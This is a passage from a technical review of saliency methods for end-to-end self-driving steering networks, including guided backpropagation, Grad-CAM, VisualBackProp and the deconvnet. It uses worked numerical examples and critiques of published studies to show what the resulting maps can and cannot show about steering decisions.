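The same happens with guided backpropagation, which also removes negative signals. An engineer who runs only the first pass might conclude that the network ignores the right lane line. Both passes are needed to show the balance between the two.

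A plain gradient contains both signs after a single pass, but the usual way of displaying it can remove them. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value at each pixel, which would show both lines but not that they affect steering in opposite directions.

The two rectified passes can both miss a feature that acts by suppressing another unit. Suppose c responds to a kerb on the left, and the network has an intermediate unit u = ReLU(5 − c) that pushes the car to the left, so that −u is part of the output. While c is below 5, raising it weakens u and moves the steering to the right. The pass from +1 stops at u because the signal there is −1. The pass from −1 gets through u but stops at c, where the signal becomes −1. The kerb therefore appears in neither picture, although the gradient with respect to c is +1. PilotNet's head has three layers of units before the output, so many such paths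 are possible.

The maps for +s and −s may also look almost the same. In Selvaraju (2016), guided backpropagation gave very similar maps for "cat" and "dog" on a photograph containing both animals. The method showed fine detail well but was poor at separating the evidence for one output from the evidence for another. A simple check for a steering network is to compare the two maps. If they look alike, neither is good evidence of what makes the network steer in a particular direction.

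Programmers working with small driving networks soon found they needed signed maps. The tutorial *Visualizing attention on self driving car* uses a toy car whose network outputs −0.93, a left turn. The tutorial makes one map of what would increase the output and another of what would decrease it. A third map, meant to show what keeps the output the same, gives the highest scores to the smallest gradients.

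That third map fails in the lane example. The two lines that keep the car straight have gradients of +1 and −1, while a patch of sky that the network ignores has a gradient of zero, so the sky would score highest.

The blog post *Visualizations for regressing wheel steering angles in self driving cars with Keras* (2016), which uses a copy of PilotNet, treats angles within 5 degrees of straight ahead differently. It takes the gradient of the inverse of the angle, with the sign adjusted, to show what would bring the angle closer to zero. This is a more sensible target, but the map still shows influences in only one direction. On a slight right turn, it shows what pushes the car left. The inverse is also undefined when the angle is exactly zero.

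The tutorial also shows how easy it is to conclude too much from a signed map. Its map of what kept the toy car turning left highlighted objects on the right side of the room. When the author painted out the lane marker, the output moved from −0.93 to almost −1. The tutorial concludes that the objects cause the left turn, but the test shows only that the network didn't need the marker to turn left. To test the objects, the author would have had to remove them, since the network might turn left in an empty room too.

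### Where to start the backward pass

An engineer also has to choose which activations to trace back. In 2017, Bojarski and colleagues started from the places where PilotNet's feature maps were most active. An engineer could instead weight the feature maps by their effect on the steering, or start from the steering output itself.

Adding one feature to the lane example shows how the results can differ. Suppose a hedge excites a third feature h, which has an activation of 9 but a weight of zero in the head:

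s = 0 × h + p − q

| Starting point | Hedge, activation 9 | Left line, activation 4 | Right line, activation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activation | shown | not shown | not shown |
| Activation times its effect on s | 0 | +4 | −4 |
| Guided backpropagation from +1 | not shown | shown | not shown |
| Guided backpropagation from −1 | not shown | not shown | shown |

The strongest activation traces back to the hedge, which, like pixel a in the three-pixel example, has no effect on the steering. The feature maps do not show this, because it depends on the weights in the head.

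The blog post's author recognised this problem in one of the post's own maps, which multiplied the average activations of the convolutional layers, an idea close to NVIDIA's VisualBackProp. The author called the map naive because it completely ignored the fully connected layers, and then used a method that weights each feature map by its effect on the output.

That method is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju's paper introduced for image classifiers. As *Grad CAM with keras vis* sets it out, Grad-CAM gives each feature map A a weight α, which is the average gradient of the output over all positions in that map. It then combines the maps:

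map = ReLU( α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + α_K A_K )

The averaging suits classifiers, because a dog's position in the photograph doesn't change its label. In a steering network, the same feature can have opposite effects on the left and the right. For example, a network might have a single feature map that responds to lane lines and has 18 columns, like PilotNet's. If the head gives a weight of +1 to the nine columns on the left and −1 to the nine on the right, the average gradient is zero. The map's weight α is then also zero, so Grad-CAM shows nothing, even if only the left line is visible and the car is turning hard to the right.

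Multiplying each activation by the gradient at its own position avoids this. If the lines excite the feature in columns 4 and 15, the result is +4 in one and −4 in the other. Grad-CAM's final ReLU would remove the negative value, so keeping it requires omitting the ReLU or running the calculation for both signs. The weighted map has only one row, so it gives no information about height.

Deconvolution from the steering output starts with a signal of +1 or −1. The signal passes back through the head's layers of 10, 50 and 100 units to the last feature maps, using the transposed weights and the chosen ReLU rule, and then continues to the pixels.

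With the deconvnet's own rule, nothing in the backward pass depends on the camera image, because PilotNet has no switches and the starting value is fixed. The deconvnet would produce one picture for all right turns and another for all left turns. To explain a particular steering decision, the backward pass has to use the forward state of the ReLUs, as the gradient and guided backpropagation do.

Du, Guo and Simpson (2019), in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition*, used gradient maps for this purpose. They trained three versions of NVIDIA's network design on road video that the online school Udacity released for a public competition. Each version used a different amount of data augmentation, meaning artificial changes to the training images such as shadows and rotations.

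| Augmentation | Steering error on validation images | What the gradient map highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0.09 | lane markings |
| Moderate | 0.10 | more of the lane markings, with more noise |
| Heavy | 0.19 | almost nothing |

The network with heavy augmentation did little better than a rule that always predicts zero, so its nearly empty map makes sense. This suggests that the maps partly reflect how well a network has learned to steer. Across different designs, however, a less sensible map did not always come from a worse network. The most accurate network in the study was a much larger one that was first trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Its map included road markings but also regularly spaced blotches, which Du and colleagues suspected were artefacts of the network's design.

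To explain a steering decision, an engineer should start from the output or from features weighted by their effect on it. The strongest activations are a poor choice for this, though they are a reasonable place to start for finding out what kinds of pattern the network has learned.

### Studies that applied deconvolution to driving networks

Few researchers have applied a deconvnet directly to a driving network. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), a survey, traces the field's saliency methods back to NVIDIA's work. It also highlights studies of causal attention, driving affordances (quantities such as the distance to the car ahead) and driving behaviour.

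Some papers use the word "deconvolution" without using the method. *Deep Steering* (2017), for example, uses it for a step of VisualBackProp that enlarges a small map to the size of the map below it.

The clearest case of direct use is by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Scene understanding in deep learning-based end-to-end controllers for autonomous vehicles*. They looked for the image regions that contributed most to a controller's commands, and they did so in two ways:

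1. They used deconvolution to project feature maps back to the image and extracted the features that contributed most.
2. They covered different parts of the image and ranked them by how much the error in the predicted command grew.

They fed the extracted regions to the controller, then trained new controllers on images processed in the same two ways and let those controllers drive in closed loop. They report that the regions from both methods were crucial and significantly affected the controllers' performance.

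Feeding only the extracted regions to the existing controller is a fair test of whether it can steer by them alone. If a controller retrained on only those regions learns to drive, the regions must contain enough information for steering, but the original network may have used something else.

An earlier study by the same group shows how this kind of retraining can mislead. *Feature Analysis and Selection for Training an End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Controller* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2017) did not use deconvolution. It used 33,700 images recorded while a person drove at a constant 60 km/h in TORCS, a racing simulator. The network had three convolutional layers and a single steering output. Unlike PilotNet, it also had max pooling, so a deconvnet would have had switches to use.

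The group trained one network on complete images and three others on images in which a white shape covered the sky, the roadside or the road. All four then drove on new tracks. On a simple track with mixed grass and sand at the roadside, they lasted as follows:

| Region covered in training | Time on the track |
|---|---|
| None | finished |
| Sky | 331 seconds |
| Roadside | 128 seconds |
| Road | 13 seconds |

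The group concluded that the road mattered most and the sky least. This ranking is plausible, and the result for the road is clear, since the network trained without it left every track within about 15 seconds. However, the networks trained on covered images drove using ordinary screenshots, which contained regions they had never seen. The network trained without the sky may therefore have failed because the sky was unfamiliar, not because it needed information from the sky. On the other four tracks, covering the sky made little difference.

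Kim and Canny mistakenly wrote that Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015) generated "deconvolution maps" of the areas that affected their network's output. *DeepDriving* trained a version of AlexNet on 484,815 TORCS images to estimate 13 quantities, such as the car's angle to the road and its distance to the lane markings, which a simple controller then used to drive.

Chen and colleagues' pictures are response maps, which show the highest response of any filter in a convolutional layer at each position. The calculation doesn't use a backward pass, the transposed filters or the fully connected layers, so the maps are evidence of what activated the filters in that layer. They showed strong responses over nearby cars in real street scenes and over lane markings in the simulator. In the lane example, such a map would be brightest over the hedge.

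For each of the 4,096 units in the first fully connected layer, the team also averaged the 100 images that excited it most. The averages showed strong links with the car's heading, the lane markings and other traffic. This too shows what excites a unit but not how the unit affects the estimates.

Perot, Jaritz and colleagues (2017) applied guided backpropagation to driving in *End-to-End Driving in a Realistic Racing Game with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their network learned a rally game by trial and error instead of by copying a driver, and they traced the signal back from the action the network chose. On snow, mountain and coast tracks, the maps highlighted the edges of the road, and they concluded that the network had learned to rely on those edges. It may well do so, since it drove on all three tracks with the image, the car's speed and its previous actions as inputs. But the maps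 add little support, because guided backpropagation tends to highlight edges anyway.

More recent work on driving networks looks for internal features and measures their effects directly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents another network's activations as features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers edited road scenes by turning a green light red or adding a stop sign or a pedestrian, and recorded how much each feature changed. Separately, they amplified each feature inside the planner and measured the change in braking. Features that responded to the edits also tended to increase braking when amplified.

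This approach measures both what excites a feature and how the feature affects the output, while a deconvnet shows only what excites the feature. The reported result covers braking, and only the features that responded most to each edit, so it doesn't show that strongly active features generally matter to a planner's output.

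## VisualBackProp: NVIDIA's deconvolution of averaged activations

A deconvnet usually traces one activation at a time, and in a network without pooling its picture hardly depends on the frame. NVIDIA's engineers wanted one picture per frame that drew on every feature map and could be computed fast enough to watch while the car was driving. In 2016, Bojarski and colleagues described their solution, VisualBackProp, which borrows the deconvnet's transposed convolution but uses none of the network's learned weights when projecting back to the image. Leaving out the weights makes the method fast but limits what its pictures can show about steering.

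### Averaging, enlarging and multiplying

The method rests on an intuition about depth. Deep feature maps should contain little that is irrelevant to the output, but they are coarse. Shallow maps are detailed but full of irrelevant edges and textures. Multiplying them together should keep the detail only where the deep layers are active. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and, in each convolutional layer, average all the feature maps after the ReLU. This leaves one map per layer.
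2. Enlarge the deepest average to the size of the map in the layer beneath, using a transposed convolution with the deepest layer's kernel size and stride. Every weight is 1 and every bias is 0.
3. Multiply the enlarged map, position by position, by the average map of the layer beneath.
4. Enlarge the product and multiply again, layer by layer, until the result has the size of the image.
5. Scale the values to run from 0 to 1. The result is the mask.

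The one-row images on which the deconvnet failed without switches show what the multiplication adds. Each layer in this example has only one filter, so no averaging is needed.

| Stage | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 1, 3, 0, 0, 2, 2 | 0, 3, 3, 0, 0, 2, 2 |
| First layer after the ReLU | 1, 2, 0, 0, 2, 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0 |
| Second layer | 3, 0, 2 | 3, 0, 2 |
| Second layer, enlarged | 3, 3, 0, 0, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 0, 0, 2, 2 |
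| Multiplied by the first layer | 3, 6, 0, 0, 4, 0 | 9, 0, 0, 0, 4, 0 |
| Enlarged to the image | 3, 9, 6, 0, 4, 4, 0 | 9, 9, 0, 0, 4, 4, 0 |
| Mask | 0.33, 1, 0.67, 0, 0.44, 0.44, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0.44, 0.44, 0 |

Unlike the deconvnet, VisualBackProp distinguishes the two images, because the first layer's activations differ and enter the product directly. In the second image it correctly puts the whole edge on the first two pixels. However, both pixels get a 1, so the mask doesn't show which side of the edge is darker, whereas the deconvnet's picture of an edge did.

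Multiplication also exaggerates contrast. If one large region is twice as active as another in all five of PilotNet's convolutional layers, its part of the mask is 2⁵ = 32 times as bright. Scaling then gives the brightest pixel in every frame a value of 1, whether the network responded strongly or barely at all. An engineer can compare pixels within one mask, but equally bright patches in different frames may come from very different levels of activity.

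### Through PilotNet's layers

A transposed convolution with kernel size k and stride s turns a map of length o into one of length

n = s(o − 1) + k

In PilotNet this doesn't always give the size of the map beneath, because the forward filters left some rows and columns uncovered.

| Map to enlarge | Kernel and stride | Size from the formula | Size needed | To add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 5, 1×18 | 3×3, stride 1 | 3×20 | 3×20 | nothing |
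| Convolution 4, 3×20 | 3×3, stride 1 | 5×22 | 5×22 | nothing |
| Convolution 3, 5×22 | 5×5, stride 2 | 13×47 | 14×47 | one row |
| Convolution 2, 14×47 | 5×5, stride 2 | 31×97 | 31×98 | one column |
| Convolution 1, 31×98 | 5×5, stride 2 | 65×199 | 66×200 | one row, one column |

The added values should be zeros because the forward filters never cover those positions. Zeros in one layer produce more zeros in the next, so the image-sized mask is black in its bottom five rows and rightmost three columns. These are the same pixels that, according to the earlier calculation, never reach PilotNet's last feature map.

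*visual_back_prop.py*, a script on GitHub that applies the method to a copy of PilotNet, handles the mismatch by specifying the size of each enlarged map. Unlike the published method, it also subtracts the mean from the deepest averaged map and divides the result by the standard deviation before the first enlargement. Columns with below-average activity become negative, so a strong edge beneath one of them can come out darker than a pixel that the network never read. Two programs described as implementations of VisualBackProp can therefore produce different masks from the same network.

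In their 2017 paper on PilotNet, Bojarski and colleagues list "nearly pixel level resolution" as one of the method's advantages. In PilotNet, the last step spreads each value over a block of 5×5 pixels, so the mask can't mark anything smaller. This is fine enough to pick out a lane marking, but not to show which of its pixels mattered.

### Patterns that come from the enlargement

A transposed convolution with a stride can put a pattern into the mask that was in neither the image nor the network's activations. Copies of PilotNet's 5×5 kernel start two pixels apart. Along one axis, three copies cover every other pixel and only two cover the pixels between. Over two axes the counts multiply, so a map that equals 1 everywhere comes out, away from its borders, as

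```
9  6  9  6
6  4  6  4
9  6  9  6
6  4  6  4
```

The brightest positions get 2.25 times as much as the dimmest.

In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) describe this effect in networks that generate images. It occurs whenever the kernel size is not divisible by the stride. These networks could in principle learn weights that cancel the pattern, but Odena et al. found that they struggle to do so. VisualBackProp cannot compensate because it keeps every weight at 1.

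Transposed convolutions with stride 1 dampen the pattern, Odena and colleagues note, and successful image generators often have one as their last layer. PilotNet has its two stride-1 layers at the deep end. On the way back they come first, and three stride-2 steps follow with nothing to smooth the result. If every average in PilotNet were 1 everywhere, the relative brightness of the columns in the middle of the mask would repeat every eight pixels:

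20, 13, 18, 13, 20, 12, 17, 12

The two networks in the *VisualBackProp* paper have a better layer order, because on the way back a stride-1 step follows each stride-2 step. With their 3×3 kernels, a stride-2 step turns a uniform map into 1s, 2s and 4s. The stride-1 step then turns those into values between 16 and 25, which vary much less proportionally.

In PilotNet, brightness varies far more between rows than between columns, because the enlargement starts from a last map that is only one row high. If every average equals 1, the relative brightness rises from 1 in the top row of the image to 47 in rows 29 and 33, then falls back to 1 in row 61. The mask would have a bright band across the middle of the image even if the network responded equally to everything.

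Part of that band reflects the network's actual connections, since a pixel in the middle feeds more units than one at the top. But having more connections doesn't give a pixel more influence if their weights are small or cancel out. The distant road may well lie in the same rows, so an engineer could mistake the band for evidence that the network responds to the horizon. Computing the mask for uniform activations gives a baseline. Dividing each enlarged map by the number of kernel copies at each position would remove both the grid and the band. For image generators, Odena and colleagues instead recommend resizing the map and then applying an ordinary convolution.

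### What the theorem proves

Bojarski and colleagues supported the method with a mathematical argument that treats the network as a system of pipes. Each pixel sends a flow into the network. Each connection multiplies the flow by its weight, and each unit loses some of it to the bias. The flow ends at the last convolutional layer.

A path is a chain of connected units from a pixel to that layer. The paper defines a pixel's contribution as

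contribution(x) = v(x) · Σ over paths of Π [ w · a / (a + b) ]

Here v(x) is the pixel's value, w is the weight of a connection, a is the activation of the unit it leads to, and b is the amount that unit's bias subtracts. The fraction a / (a + b) is the share of the incoming flow that remains after the bias subtracts b. Π is the product of these factors along the path.

The theorem concerns what VisualBackProp computes. Multiplying out its steps gives, up to a constant c,

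mask(x) = c · Σ over paths of Π a

Both expressions sum over the same paths and drop any path that includes an inactive unit, but the mask leaves out the weights and biases. The paper argues that this makes little difference for small kernels, so the mask approximates the contribution well. It leaves to future work whether the mask at least puts pixels in roughly the right order.

The first of the one-row images shows that the order can be wrong even with a kernel of two weights.

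| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Contribution to the last layer | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mask before scaling | 3 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 5, the sum of the second layer's values, as they should. Pixel 2 contributes nothing because it raises one first-layer response by 1 and lowers the neighbouring one by 1, and both feed the same second-layer unit. The mask ignores the minus sign and counts both connections as positive, so pixel 2 gets the highest value.

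A real network has many paths even when its kernels are small. PilotNet's layers have 24, 36, 48, 64 and 64 feature maps, so a single chain of positions from a pixel to the last layer can run through about 170 million combinations of maps, each with its own weights.

The mask and the contributions in this example still point to the same two edges and differ only in which pixel of each edge matters. The VisualBackProp researchers claim to identify sets of pixels that contribute together, not individual pixels. They also tried a slower version that computes the exact contribution, and report seeing no difference in their experiments. The approximation may be good enough for something the size of a lane line.

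Ignoring signs matters more when one feature suppresses another. Suppose the convolutional layers contain both the kerb feature c from the earlier example and the unit u = ReLU(5 − c), which pushes the car to the left. When c is 4, u is 1 and their product is 4, so the mask highlights the kerb. When c is 6, the kerb suppresses the push to the left completely, but u and the product are both 0, so the mask is black there.

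By the theorem, if a pixel's value is exactly zero before scaling, every path from it meets an inactive unit. A small enough change to that pixel can't alter the last feature maps or the steering, whatever weights the head has, unless a unit's input is exactly at the ReLU's threshold. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for a pixel whose value is merely low, and a large change, such as removing the kerb, may switch an inactive unit back on.

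### Opposite steering, identical masks

PilotNet's steering output is

1/r = h(A₅)

where A₅ stands for the last set of feature maps and h for the head. The mask depends on A₁ to A₅, the feature maps of the five convolutional layers. The image and the convolutional weights determine all of these, and h appears nowhere in the calculation.

Suppose an engineer replaces h with −h by flipping the signs of the output unit's ten weights and one constant, which are 11 of PilotNet's 252,219 parameters. The altered network turns left wherever the original turned right, but both produce the same mask for every image. The masks would also stay the same if the engineer filled the head with random numbers, or with zeros so that the car always drove straight.

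An identical mask is defensible for the reversed network because both networks depend on the same pixels and differ only in the direction of the response. The mask is more misleading when the head gives little weight to the strongest features, as in the hedge example. Suppose the last layer has two feature maps, one for shadows, which the head weights at 0, and one for lane lines, which it weights at 1.

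| | At the shadow | At the lane line |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow feature | 10 | 0 |
| Lane feature | 0 | 2 |
| Average of the two maps | 5 | 1 |
| Contribution to the steering | 0 | 2 |

If the earlier layers respond equally in both places, the mask is five times as bright at the shadow as at the lane line, although the lane line accounts for the entire steering output. Swapping the two weights would make the shadow account for the entire output, but the mask would not change. An engineer therefore cannot use this mask to tell whether a car is following a lane marking or the shadow beside it.

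Averaging also biases the mask towards features that activate many filters. PilotNet's last convolutional layer has 64 maps. If a lane line produces an activation of 10 in one map and 0 in the rest, the average is about 0.16. If a patch of rough texture produces an activation of 1 in all 64, the average is 1. The mask would be brighter at the texture even if the head relied entirely on the lane filter.

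Training does give the head an indirect influence on the masks, because it adjusts the convolutional filters and the head together. Farsang and Grosu (2026) make this point in *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* about networks with the same convolutional design but different controllers. Training the two together makes the masks more likely to land on useful things but, as with the deconvnet's reconstructions, doesn't guarantee that they will in a particular frame.

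### What NVIDIA saw in its masks

Bojarski and colleagues tested the method on road video from Udacity, whose data Du and colleagues later used too. They trained on 190,000 images and tested on 20,000, all taken by the central camera while the car was travelling faster than 5 metres per second. Two networks learned to predict the steering wheel angle from these images, one with a view about twice as tall as the other's.

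The team computed masks for the same image after 0.1, 0.5, 1, 4, 16 and 32 epochs (passes through the training data). The highlighting gradually became concentrated on the lane markings. Since the method uses no labels and no information about the head, this shows that training for steering alone made the convolutional layers respond to lane markings.

The masks for test images varied with the scene:

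- **Horizontal markings:** Both networks' masks left out lines painted across the road, which have no bearing on steering.
- **Shadows:** The masks included lane markings only between the shadows, where the markings were visible.
- **Other cars:** In one set of frames, the masks of the network with the taller view highlighted other cars instead of lane markings.
- **A missing marking:** The left-hand marking disappeared between two consecutive frames, and the highlighting moved to the marking on the right. The steering error went from −2.65 to 3.21 degrees.

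The pair with the missing marking is the most informative about steering. A human driver is unlikely to have turned the wheel by almost 6 degrees between two frames, so most of that change probably came from the network's output. This is consistent with the network having used the left-hand marking, but the frames may have differed in other ways, and a single pair can't rule those out as the cause.

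On one sharp turn, the network with the taller view was wrong by 20.74 degrees, and its mask highlighted what the paper calls a low-quality visual cue. The paper presents this as a correlation between poor cues and large errors, but it is based on very few examples. A poor mask may be a useful warning sign, but a good mask doesn't rule out an error of the same size, because a fault in the network's head could cause one even when the mask highlights the lane markings.

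The team compared VisualBackProp with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the network's output among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. On a laptop graphics chip, LRP took 24.6 milliseconds per mask and VisualBackProp took 2.0, fast enough for an engineer to watch the masks during a drive.

The method is fast because it works with one map per layer. Based on PilotNet's published sizes, a forward pass through its convolutional layers takes about 27 million multiplications. Averaging, enlarging and multiplying the maps takes about 200,000 operations, less than 1% of that number. The method therefore easily meets its target of using less computation than one forward pass. Bojarski and colleagues repeated that target when they presented the method at the robotics conference ICRA in 2018.

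The paper also reports that the two methods' masks looked very similar. LRP starts from the output, so its maps depend on the head, and the resemblance suggests that leaving out the head changed little on those images. But the comparison was by eye and covered a small selection of frames. The team acknowledged that no standardised measure of a visualisation's quality existed at the time. Two maps can also look alike because both follow strong edges, in which case their agreement is weak evidence about steering.

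The best-known examples are in the 2017 PilotNet paper. On a road with painted lanes, the mask highlighted the lane lines and the bases of other cars but not a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. On a street without markings, it highlighted the parked cars that indicated the edge of the road, and on another road, the grass at the edge. On a monitor in the test car, the mask also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle. Bojarski and colleagues believed the training data contained no such vehicle, at least in that pose.

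They concluded that PilotNet had learned to recognise subtle features such as unusual types of vehicle. The mask supports only the weaker claim that the construction vehicle excited filters in every convolutional layer. A large object with strong edges might do that even if no filter distinguished vehicles from, say, piles of building materials. To support the claim about recognition, the team would have had to compare the vehicle's activations with those for other objects of similar size and contrast. In a separate test, the team shifted the highlighted pixels to examine whether the highlighted objects affected the steering.

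### Later uses

Researchers soon applied VisualBackProp to other steering networks, sometimes with changes that affect what the masks mean. *Deep Steering* adds the average map back in after each multiplication. With M for a layer's average and U for the enlarged map from above, its rule is

M × U + M = M × (1 + U)

The published method removes anything that the deeper layers don't respond to, because U is then zero. The modified rule keeps M in those places. This helps to preserve detail, but a pixel can now be bright even where the deeper layers are inactive, and its brightness may reflect only an early edge filter. The masks highlighted lane markings, nearby vehicles and the outline of a valley. The outline may have helped to predict the road's course, or it may just have been a sharp edge against the sky.

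*Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) uses the masks to train a second network to predict PilotNet's steering errors. The researchers deliberately trained PilotNet only weakly so that it would make many errors, then computed a mask for every frame as input to the second network. This makes practical use of the earlier observation about poor cues. Predicting errors requires less of the masks than explaining decisions, because a mask can help as long as it looks different when PilotNet steers poorly, even if the highlighted pixels aren't the cause.

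The same paper misleadingly describes VisualBackProp as a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP redistributes the network's output, which VisualBackProp never uses.

More recent studies often need maps that depend on the output. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) examines whether flipping the training images before fine-tuning helps a steering model adapt to Australian highways, where traffic keeps to the left. It compares saliency maps to see how the adaptation changes the model's use of the image. It names Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a neutral image and the real one, as widely used techniques. VisualBackProp would be risky for such a comparison because, if the fine-tuning changed only the head, its masks would be identical before and after, even if the steering had changed greatly.

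VisualBackProp is still in use. Farsang and Grosu applied it in 2026 to lane-keeping networks that combine convolutional layers with a recurrent controller, which keeps a memory of earlier frames. They compared nine types of controller, each with 19 neurons, on roads in summer and winter. The summer masks for an LSTM, a standard type of recurrent network, included irrelevant parts of the image, while the masks for controllers whose equations imitate chemical synapses mostly covered the road.

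The LSTM's masks show that the convolutional layers trained alongside it responded to the sides of the image. Farsang and Grosu concluded from these masks that the LSTM takes irrelevant parts of the image into account when it decides how to steer. The masks can't establish that, because they are computed without the controller, and the LSTM may have disregarded those responses. Its validation error was 0.145, close to the 0.142 of the design they judged the most interpretable, so any irrelevant responses did little harm to its predictions. The masks also cover only the current frame, while a recurrent controller's command depends partly on what it has stored from earlier frames.

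Farsang and Grosu also measured how much the masks changed when they added random noise to the images. They compared 1,600 pairs of masks using the structural similarity index, which is 1 when two pictures are identical. Their preferred version of the controllers modelled on chemical synapses had the most stable masks. This test is useful for judging how the convolutional layers cope with noise, and it compares the masks numerically, whereas NVIDIA had relied on visual judgement. It doesn't measure whether the masks are accurate, because a method that produced the same mask for every image would also score 1.

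## Does the picture depend on the trained weights and the output?

VisualBackProp leaves out the head, so its masks can't show how the head uses the features they highlight. Guided backpropagation can start from the steering output and pass through the head, but the head may still have little effect on the picture. If a picture would look the same for a different output, or for a network with random weights, it reflects the photograph more than the network. Several research groups have tested image classifiers for this by changing the chosen unit, the output or the weights and comparing the pictures.

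### Choosing a different unit

In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi studied the deconvnet as one of a family of backward methods. All of these methods use transposed filters, and each also needs a rule for ReLUs and a rule for max pooling. They combined four ReLU rules with two kinds of unpooling, one that uses the switches and one that puts each value at the centre of its region, to get eight methods.

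| Rule at each ReLU | Name of the method with switches | Edges of the photograph visible |
|---|---|---|
| Keep positive backward signals | deconvnet | yes |
| Keep signals where the forward input was positive | gradient map | no |
| Apply both conditions | guided backpropagation | yes |
| Let everything through | no common name | no |

For the test photograph, edges appeared only with the rules that removed negative backward signals. Switches made the pictures only slightly clearer. Applying both ReLU conditions without switches arguably gave a crisper picture than the deconvnet with switches. The deconvnet depends on switches more than guided backpropagation does, because they are its only record of the image.

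A second experiment tested the choice of unit. Each backward method computes

picture = B(e, r)

where e specifies the units to start from and r is what the forward pass recorded: the switches, the active ReLUs or both. Mahendran and Vedaldi passed a photograph of a house through AlexNet and kept r fixed. They set e first to the most active unit, then to another unit chosen at random, and finally to a random positive mixture of all the units in the layer. For the deconvnet, the gradient map and the combined method alike, the pictures barely differed, particularly when they started from the deepest layer.

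Mahendran and Vedaldi compared r to the phases in a Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves. The phase of a wave determines where its peaks fall. Randomising the strengths of the waves but keeping their phases leaves the outlines of the original image visible. The switches and the record of active ReLUs similarly preserve where features occurred but not how strong they were.

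Zeiler and Fergus's pictures can still be useful despite this result. The two researchers searched a whole validation set for the images that most activated each feature map, so their choice of photographs carried information about the feature. An engineer who wants to explain a particular frame can't choose the image that way. If steering networks behave as AlexNet did, the pictures for a lane feature and a shadow feature in the same frame could look alike.

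In PilotNet, the deconvnet has the opposite fault. PilotNet has no pooling, so r is empty and the picture depends only on e. Guided backpropagation still records which ReLUs were active, but this record contains less information about the image than switches do. When Mahendran and Vedaldi trained networks to rebuild photographs from a classifier's output and the recorded information, the error was 36% lower with the switches than with the active ReLUs. Supplying both reduced it by a further 15%. The recorded information may therefore dominate the picture less in PilotNet than in AlexNet, though their experiments don't measure this.

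They also used the pictures to separate the main object from the background in 4,276 photographs. With AlexNet, the average overlap with the correct outline was 57% for the gradient map, 48% for the deconvnet, and 46% for a fixed blob used in place of the map. Comparing against a fixed blob would also be useful for driving, because the road occupies much the same place in every frame and a map could look sensible just by always being bright there.

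### Why guided backpropagation copies the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what these methods produce in a network with random weights. Their simplest network has an input layer, one convolutional layer with ReLUs, and one fully connected layer that gives a score for each class:

score_k = Σ over i and j of V_ijk · ReLU(w_i · y_j)

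Here y_j is the image patch at position j, w_i is filter i, and V_ijk is class k's weight for filter i at position j. All the weights are random, with an average of zero.

The backward pass builds the picture patch by patch. At each position it adds up copies of the filters, and the method determines which copies to include:

- **Gradient:** filters that responded to the patch, multiplied by V, whether V is positive or negative
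- **Deconvnet:** all filters, but only where V is positive
- **Guided backpropagation:** filters that responded, and only where V is positive

In an invented example with patches of two pixels, a layer contains each of eight filters twice, once with V = 1 and once with V = −1. The filters are (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1), (0, −1) and (1, −1). The patch (3, 1) gives positive responses for (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, −1).

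| Method | What it adds up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the four responding filters, added once and subtracted once | (0, 0) |
| Deconvnet | all eight filters | (0, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | the four responding filters | (3, 1) |

Guided backpropagation returns the patch itself, although neither the filters nor the class weights are trained. The filters that respond to a patch point roughly in its direction, so their sum does too. With eight filters, the copy is only rough. The patch (2, 1) activates the same four filters, so guided backpropagation would also return (3, 1) for it. In a network with random weights, the filters in the first two rows don't cancel exactly, and what remains is noise.

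Nie and colleagues proved the general version. As the number of filters grows, the average of those that respond to a patch y approaches a multiple of

y / |y|

where |y| is the length of the patch as a vector. Putting all the patches back in place gives approximately the original image, for every class. The division by |y| means that patches with small pixel values come back as strongly as those with large ones, so the approximation works best when the patches have similar lengths.

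With max pooling, the deconvnet also begins to copy the image. A filter that doesn't respond at a position outputs zero there, which is rarely the maximum of its pooling region, so the switches return signals mostly to positions where the filter did respond. This supplies the condition that the deconvnet lacked without pooling. The match isn't perfect, and Nie and colleagues suggest this may explain the texture-like patterns in the deconvnet's pictures.

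Their experiments agreed with the theory. They gave a photograph of a cat to a network with random weights, 256 filters of 7×7 pixels, a stride of 2 and no pooling. Guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while the gradient and the deconvnet produced noise. When they added max pooling, the deconvnet's picture became recognisable too. In a random version of VGG-16, a much deeper classifier with max pooling, guided backpropagation and the deconvnet both reproduced the fine details of the image.

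Small filters are part of the explanation, because it takes fewer filters to give a good average when each has fewer weights. Guided backpropagation gave a worse picture in a network with 70,000 hidden units, each connected to the entire image, than in a convolutional network with 64 filters.

### What training changes

Unlike random filters, trained filters don't point in every direction. Many first-layer filters respond to edges, so a patch without an edge may activate none of them and drop out of the picture. Later layers remove more patches. According to Nie and colleagues, the result is a partial copy of the image, and the trained convolutional layers determine which parts it keeps.

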